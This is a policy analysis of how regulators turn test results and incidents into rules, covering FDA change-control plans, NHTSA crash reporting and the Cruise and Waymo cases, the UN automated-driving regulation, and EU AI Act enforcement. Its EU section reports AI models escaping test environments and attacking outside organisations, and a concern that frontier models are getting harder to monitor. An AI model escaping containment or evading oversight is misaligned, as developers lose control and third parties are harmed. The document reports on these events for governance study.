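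Errors in the tests are harder to control over a long series of updates, especially when the patient population also changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) found that existing methods gave error limits too wide to be useful over realistic periods. Those methods also measured error only relative to the best available series of updates, which could itself be poor. The FDA asks for an assessment of the cumulative effect of all planned changes, but lets each plan specify its own statistical tests.

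### The manufacturer marks its own test

FDA reviews the test method before the first update, but the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether each update has passed. FDA does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, even if the manufacturer later applies for a different change. This resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to check parts of the 737 MAX, although FDA at least fixes the pass criteria beforehand.

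FDA relies on the threat of enforcement. The manufacturer must keep records of its tests, and a device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, so FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. This should deter open violations, but FDA is less likely to catch a company that follows the written protocol while choosing favourable test cases, unless an inspector examines the data. Having an independent laboratory hold the test set would address both this problem and the reuse of test data, but it would take additional time and money.

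FDA still requires the initial review. It recently refused to exempt software that helps detect disease in medical images, and reaffirmed change plans as its preferred way to handle later modifications, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

### The product changes, but the rule does not

A change control plan lets a manufacturer release product improvements sooner. Test results determine whether the manufacturer may release a new version, but they do not change the minimum performance levels, the protocol or FDA's policy. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. A failed test blocks only the new version, so the old one stays in use even if it has become unreliable.

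The statute also does not require FDA to collect results across companies and revise its requirements in response, as planned adaptation would. Manufacturers record failed updates in their own files, so FDA could miss a pattern that affects many similar devices. The agency revises its policy through a separate and much slower process. More than five and a half years passed between the 2019 discussion paper and the first final guidance. For generative AI, FDA (2026) began with another discussion paper in August. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November.

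The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defined at the first conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale). However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

This approach depends on knowing in advance what an update will do. In one of FDA's examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to detect sudden deterioration more reliably and finds that it can now also predict deterioration before it starts. The company did not plan for that ability or for a way to test it, so it must submit a new application before offering the feature. Developers of frontier models often cannot list what the next round of training will add, so a plan like FDA's would exclude many of their most important changes.

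Advance approval would suit some AI controls better. For example, a developer and a regulator could agree that the developer may replace a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons whenever a new version stays within fixed limits on how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. The developer could then respond to a new jailbreak within days. But attackers change their methods to get past each version, so the test set would become outdated much faster than a collection of chest scans. The plan would therefore have to require new attacks in every test.

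## Automated driving: from crash reports to recalls and new rules

FDA leaves the records of failed updates with the manufacturer, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles in the US, has required companies to report automated-driving crashes since June 2021. Automated driving therefore has the longest record of mandatory reporting for AI that controls a machine. Companies have sometimes fixed a fault within weeks after it first appeared. General rules have changed much more slowly, often for reasons unrelated to the crashes.

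NHTSA relies heavily on evidence from vehicles already on the road. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety standards contain no test of how well an automated system drives. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the product and fix it. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

### Who must report what, and how fast

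NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the companies it names, including carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators. It covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human keeps watching the road. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if either type of system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

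The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, this also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and some with less damage, such as when the car hits an object. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including the press, even if it has not confirmed the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

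The 2025 amendment relaxed these duties.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| First report of the worst crashes | Within one day | Within five days |
| Minor ADS crashes | Any property damage | Damage above $1,000, and some cheaper crashes |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Updates | At set intervals | When the company learns something new |
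| Month without a crash | Company reports anyway | No report |

NHTSA expects the time companies spend on reporting to fall from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The agency's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", as FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports. Dropping duplicate and empty reports loses little evidence. The longer deadline matters more, because every car in a fleet may share the same fault. In October 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about 2 million miles a week, or about 1.4 million miles every five days.

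### Crash counts without mileage

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a presentation published by NHTSA, counts 1,493 separate crashes with an active ADS from July 2021 to June 2025. A private tracker, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, lists 2,686 reports, the newest from July 2026. The two figures are not comparable because one crash can produce several reports and the tracker includes only vehicles that match its own lists.

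Neither total gives a crash rate, because companies need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, as NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns. Tesla had reported 15 incidents from a robotaxi fleet of fewer than 40 vehicles in Austin, Texas, according to Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes*. That would be 30 incidents per million miles if the cars had driven 500,000 miles, but 3 per million if they had driven 5 million. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can compare its cars with human drivers. The comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, favours Waymo. But companies with poor records have less reason to volunteer their mileage, so the available comparisons may make the industry as a whole look safer than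 it is.

Better monitoring can also make a company look worse, because it learns of more crashes. Robotaxis usually send detailed data to their operator immediately, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep crash descriptions confidential, and Tesla withholds its descriptions from the public files. Without a description, outsiders can see that a crash happened but not what the software did.

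The order's most important gap is that it covers only crashes. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing, the company does not have to report it unless someone or something gets hit. NHTSA can investigate such near misses, but it has to learn about them some other way.

### Cruise and the missing part of a crash report

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

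The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The staff relied on a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate the matter later found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not spoken up. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, as did the update ten days later.

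The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash.

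Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Cruise's first reports described the crash but not the fault that led to the recall. The video showed the fault because it recorded what the car did after its first stop. This is a good reason to require companies to preserve and hand over raw recordings as well as their own summaries. The DMV's power over permits also mattered because it let the state stop Cruise's driverless service immediately, while engineers were still working on the software.

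### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped but set off again too early. The dates below come mainly from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and from the agency's investigation files.

| Date | Event | Days since first known incident |
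|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident of this fault | 0 |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a fix | 56 |
| 24 November 2025 | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall | 63 |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus that is picking up pupils in Austin | 112 |
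| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate | 410 |

The problem was a side effect of a software update. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users, and the software could then determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move. The fix gave staying still priority over moving out of the way.

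NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo car had driven around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. Nobody was hurt, so no crash report was due, and the crash-reporting order played no part in starting the investigation. However, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its required report five days later. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation that cites the report.

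Waymo had also installed the school bus fix before it announced a recall. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall. By then every affected car had the new software. The recall still mattered because it put Waymo's remedy on the official record and gave NHTSA something specific to check.

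Doubts about the fix arose early. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations and said five happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since installation took until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

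The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it. Human oversight was supposed to help the software with uncertain cases, but here the human made the mistake, and a fix for the software's priorities would not have prevented it.

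In November 2026 NHTSA disclosed that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year. If there had been 10 incidents a month before the fix and 5 a month during the nine or so school months that followed, the fix would have halved the rate, yet 45 of the 65 incidents would have come after it. The true numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA treated the total as confidential in its filing, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

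NHTSA could have checked the results sooner. Many school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the agency could have agreed with Waymo and the school districts on a monthly count of passing Waymo cars per million miles, and on how high the count would have to be for NHTSA to reopen the case. Instead, almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the formal inquiry into whether it had worked.

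Waymo has also had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. In a June 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that Waymo's cars might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars were nevertheless involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, all without collisions. The California DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November it had no final fix, so the danger is removed only while the cars stay off freeways.

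### A better product under the same rule

A recall, like an airworthiness directive, applies to a particular product, so Waymo's recalls created no duty for its competitors. A rule change would apply to every company, including those that have yet to launch a service. It could require them to show that their cars stay stopped until a school bus turns off its signals.

McCray and colleagues used NHTSA's studies of its older safety rules as their example of learning without changing, and the agency's record on automated driving looks similar. It has used crash reports to decide what to investigate and to seek recalls, but the main federal policy changes since April 2025 have removed obstacles for the industry without setting requirements for how these systems drive.

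The amended reporting order was part of a policy framework that the Department of Transportation announced that month. The framework also opened an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). The programme had previously covered only imported automated vehicles that did not meet every federal standard. In August 2025 NHTSA exempted a vehicle made by the robotaxi company Zoox, and in September it announced three rulemakings to update standards written for cars with human drivers, according to Safe Self Drive's *The AV Monthly Supercut* (2026). Such standards assume, for instance, that someone inside needs a clear view through the windscreen. Updating them makes sense because of how the vehicles are designed, not because of their crash record.

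Even the duty to report is temporary. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes the agency's earlier plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation before April 2026, when an earlier version was due to expire. The 2025 amendment instead extended the order until April 2028. If NHTSA neither renews nor replaces it by then, the country will lose its only national collection of these crash reports.

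### What California changed

California offers better evidence that incidents can change general rules. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls its most significant update since it first permitted driverless cars in 2018. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for permits, reporting, enforcement and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The new rules apply to every manufacturer, but they also allow companies to test and deploy heavy trucks, which the state had excluded.

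The rules on emergencies and traffic violations have the clearest link to past incidents. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly that driverless cars were blocking its crews, and police had no practical way to ticket a car without a driver. The state legislature responded in 2024 by passing AB 1777, whose requirements took effect in July 2026. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Police can issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer when its car commits a moving violation.

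Those notices partly fill the gap in the federal order, because they record dangerous driving that did not end in a crash. Their effect depends on what the DMV does with them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that just keeping count might be enough to motivate it. The count would be more useful if a set number of similar violations per million miles triggered a review of the permit.

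The rules took far longer than the product fixes. Cruise recalled its software 36 days after its crash, but the DMV's new regulations came almost 31 months after the crash, which was only one of several influences on them. In the meantime the DMV had to rely on its permit powers, and it still does when a new danger appears. In 2023 it suspended all of Cruise's driverless service, while in 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company continue on other roads. A narrower order disrupts a company's service less, which may make a regulator more willing to act early.

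### The UN regulation on automated driving

Many countries outside the United States require manufacturers to get official approval before selling a new type of vehicle, and they often use rules agreed at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). The forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185.

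The regulation is not yet in force. Under the 1958 agreement that governs it, participating countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, and objections from more than a fifth of them would block it. It therefore cannot take effect before late December 2026, and January 2027 is more likely.

A manufacturer seeking approval must provide several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management:** Auditors examine how the company finds and handles risks throughout the system's life, including when it updates the software.
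- **Safety case:** The company must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Tests:** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company must also show that its simulations are credible.
- **Monitoring in service:** After approval, the company must keep checking how the system performs and report what it finds.

The school bus fault shows how these parts could work together. The safety case would include the claim that a car stays still until the bus switches off its signals. Simulations could test that claim with many combinations of road layout and traffic, and a track test could check a few of them with a real bus. Auditors would ask how the company ensures that updating its prediction software does not change behaviour elsewhere. If the fault still got through, monitoring should reveal it once the cars were on the road.

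The regulation relies more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Like a broadly worded duty, this approach can cover new dangers without an amendment, but authorities in different countries may disagree about how much risk is reasonable. The manufacturer also writes its own safety case, though with a fixed test it could design its system just to pass.

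Findings from the road should first reach the authority that approved the vehicle, which can demand a correction or withdraw the approval, but these measures again apply to a product and leave the regulation unchanged. Changing the regulation requires a working group to draft an amendment and WP.29 to adopt it, after which countries have another six months to object. Earlier UN guidelines also called for using companies' experience on the road to add scenarios to a shared test library, which could help other manufacturers sooner than an amendment would.

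The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement. WP.29 prepared a similar global technical regulation for countries outside the agreement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country would have to adopt it through its own rulemaking, so it does not bind American companies unless NHTSA adopts it.

The working group is already listing possible amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* shows that the group wants to revisit the requirements for the safety case and in-service monitoring. It also lists subjects the first version does not address, including remote assistance, the control that failed in Austin in January 2026.

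## The EU AI Act: legal routes from a test to a changed rule

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose, so software that ranked job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use to discuss a diagnosis, write a poem or produce computer code. The draft law assigned each system one purpose and had no suitable category for a model with so many uses, so EU legislators had to rework it.

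The European Parliament responded by adding rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply whatever people use the model for. These rules became Chapter V of the Act. Parliament could add them because the bill was still under negotiation. If the Act had passed before ChatGPT appeared, Parliament would have had to wait for the Commission, which alone can propose amendments to a law in force, and then negotiate again. Even so, the Act did not enter into force until August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

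### Routes for general-purpose models

The strictest duties in Chapter V apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises this work.

The table lists the ways evidence about a model can lead to action. The article numbers follow Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks the 2026 changes.

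| Route | Who starts it | Evidence needed | Time | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute threshold (Art. 51) | Commission | Technical change, such as better algorithms | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Apparently none |
| Expert alert (Art. 90) | Scientific panel | Reasons to suspect a risk | No deadline for a response | None announced |
| Information request (Art. 91) | Commission | A stated purpose | Commission sets a deadline each time | Since August 2026 |
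| Model evaluation (Art. 92) | AI Office | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | No fixed limit | None announced |
| Corrective measures and fines (Arts. 93, 101) | Commission | A breach, or serious concern after an evaluation | No fixed limit | None announced |
| Code of practice (Art. 56) | AI Office, with developers and experts | None specified | About nine months for the first code | In place since July 2025 |

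Only a new threshold or a new code would change the rules for developers in general. The other routes lead to action against one company or one model.

### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission therefore does not have to prove that each large model is dangerous.

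The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. After the Commission adopts the change, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. This period is short for a general rule, although drafting and consultation come first. At AISI's February 2026 doubling time, models' ability at cybersecurity tasks would grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

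Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold is less clear. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP with only 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the threshold would miss the new model. To keep covering that ability, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to an eighth. But the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, so the threshold may instead need to rise to avoid covering many models that are no longer near the frontier. Tests can show how much ability a given amount of computation now produces, but they cannot settle whether the law should track a fixed level of danger or the leading models.

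Under Article 52, the Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. A capability test can therefore bring a model under the strict duties without changing the threshold. The designation covers only that model, so the Commission would have to repeat the process for a similar model from another developer.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

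The Act also gives outside experts a formal way to issue warnings through a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms. They include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who led the reports on AI safety and auditing discussed earlier.

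The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, but it does not need proof. This low standard suits a body that cannot compel a developer to let it test a model. The AI Office may then use its powers to investigate, but Article 90 does not require it to. The EPA Administrator, by contrast, must justify in writing any important departure from the expert committee's advice.

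So far the panel's influence has been informal. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the second meeting, on 23 November, members were still defining their first projects, on topics such as cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

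### Evaluations, orders and fines

The Commission normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

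If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company can be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as for breaching its main duties. Cruise's incomplete crash reports are a good argument for penalising refusals and misleading answers too.

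These powers depend on people who can test frontier models. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that a model might evade human oversight, The Irish Times reported in March 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that in November it was still gathering expert advice on how to run evaluations from inside a developer.

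Until that capacity exists, the AI Office will rely heavily on what developers tell it. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object to this reliance in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to check for itself what developers claim about computation and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with its full powers, up to removing models from the market.

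### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of these powers concerns two incidents that became public in summer 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

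In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

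Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings in December, the formal process will start about five months after OpenAI's disclosure.

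Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October of whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

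The text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would add little. But a broad reading of Article 55 would leave the largest developers with almost no exemption. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. An escaped agent does reach real systems, but its developer planned a test in a closed environment, so this exclusion may not help the Commission much.

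The exemption applies to work done before a model is on the market, so it would be a weaker defence if a company had been testing a model it already sold. The Act clearly covers risk management for products already on sale, so the Commission could also ask whether the incidents reveal that this was poor.

If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because testing is where a developer is most likely to discover that a model can escape, and such an escape is the closest thing AI has to an aviation near miss. The Commission would have to propose new legislation to close the gap, because its power to adopt delegated acts does not extend to Article 2.

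### The code of practice

Revising the code of practice would be a faster way to apply the lessons to other developers. The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and the code gives the practical detail, such as how to assess a systemic risk and when to report an incident. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024 with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups, and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

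Revising the code would not require a vote in Parliament. If the AI Office concluded that test environments were too easy to escape, it could work with developers and experts on a stricter containment commitment. However, companies that had signed the code could reject the change, and the result might be weaker than an order. The Commission can give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, which would reduce the advantage of not signing.

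Article 56 lets the AI Office encourage a review of the code "as appropriate", but does not oblige it to act on a bad test result. Signatories already meet in a taskforce. At its third meeting they discussed how to forecast future capabilities and identify harmful manipulation, according to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Such meetings could bring test results into the code, but they also give the companies a regular chance to influence it.

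### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

High-risk systems under the Act include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as machinery. Providers must ensure, among other things, that these systems are accurate and robust and that people can oversee them, but the Act does not set numerical thresholds for these properties.

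Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill the gap. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Without a standard, an engineer and a lawyer may interpret the law quite differently, and neither can easily check the other's work. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who hears "assess robustness" and looks for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer thinks about obligations and the state of the art.

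The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and the standards providers need in practice still lacked the Commission's approval when *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) examined the system. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies faced binding duties without the main tool for showing they complied.

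In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, opposed a delay but insisted that the standards must be ready, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. But two months later the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for Annex III systems would apply six months after the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were available, and those for Annex I products 12 months after. If that decision never came, the duties would start on backstop dates in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

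Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional start in favour of fixed dates. They agreed on the main compromise in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
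|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the tools were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the tools were ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators made the Commission's latest possible dates the fixed start dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the tools were ready, the Annex III duties would have started on 1 June 2027 under its scheme, half a year earlier than under the final law.

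The conditional start would have tied a legal duty to evidence, but companies could not have known the date until the Commission made its decision, and six months is a short time to prepare a complex product. Companies also help write the standards, so those that wanted a later start would have gained from slow progress, at least until the backstop date. A fixed date removes the benefit of delay and lets companies plan, but it applies whether or not the standards are finished. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. The Commission can reduce this risk under Article 41, which allows it to write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies do not deliver.

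In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus for mostly buying time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did little to change this. Her objection has some force, because the Omnibus postponed the duties but left most of their content unchanged. A shortage of standards prompted the delay. Nobody had tested high-risk systems under the new rules and found the duties too strict or too weak.

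The Omnibus nevertheless shows that the EU can amend this statute in about eight months when the Commission makes a proposal and a deadline is approaching. Fixing a defect with no deadline would probably take longer. Legislators also used the Omnibus to change the substance of the Act where they agreed on a harm, by banning AI systems for making sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

### Sandboxes and their yearly reports

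A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision. The UK's financial regulator launched the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have copied the idea, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, every EU country must have at least one for AI. The authorities will not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

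Article 57 also contains the Act's most direct link between a test and a rule. The authorities that run a sandbox must send the AI Office and the AI Board a yearly report covering results, incidents, lessons learnt and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. An authority therefore has an official way to report that a requirement is impossible to test or that a dangerous system passes every test.

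Such evidence will not be available soon. The Omnibus postponed the deadline for opening the sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that waits until the deadline will report in August 2028. The Act also does not require the Commission to respond to the recommendations, so a report could identify a bad rule without leading to any change.

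Experience in finance suggests that this is a real danger. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of a decade of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to improvements in the wider regulatory system. They conclude that a sandbox needs clear aims from the start, comparable reports, a record of negative results and an established route for findings to influence the rules. Participation is also voluntary, and companies with the most to hide are unlikely to apply, so regulators will learn more from a sandbox about unclear rules than about reckless developers.

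### The yearly review of two lists

Article 5 of the Act lists the practices dangerous enough to ban outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. *Article 112 Evaluation and Review* requires the Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs to change and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council.

The Commission can change Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. To add a use, it must show that the use falls within one of the annex's existing areas, such as employment or education, and that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 7 counts past harm as evidence, including harm documented in reports to national authorities. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, so incident reports can lead it to add or remove uses within months.

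Adding a new area to Annex III or changing the list of banned practices requires legislation, as the ban on sexual deepfakes did. This protects legal certainty, because the Commission cannot outlaw a company's product on its own, but it also makes a ban, the strongest response to a new danger, slower than any other.

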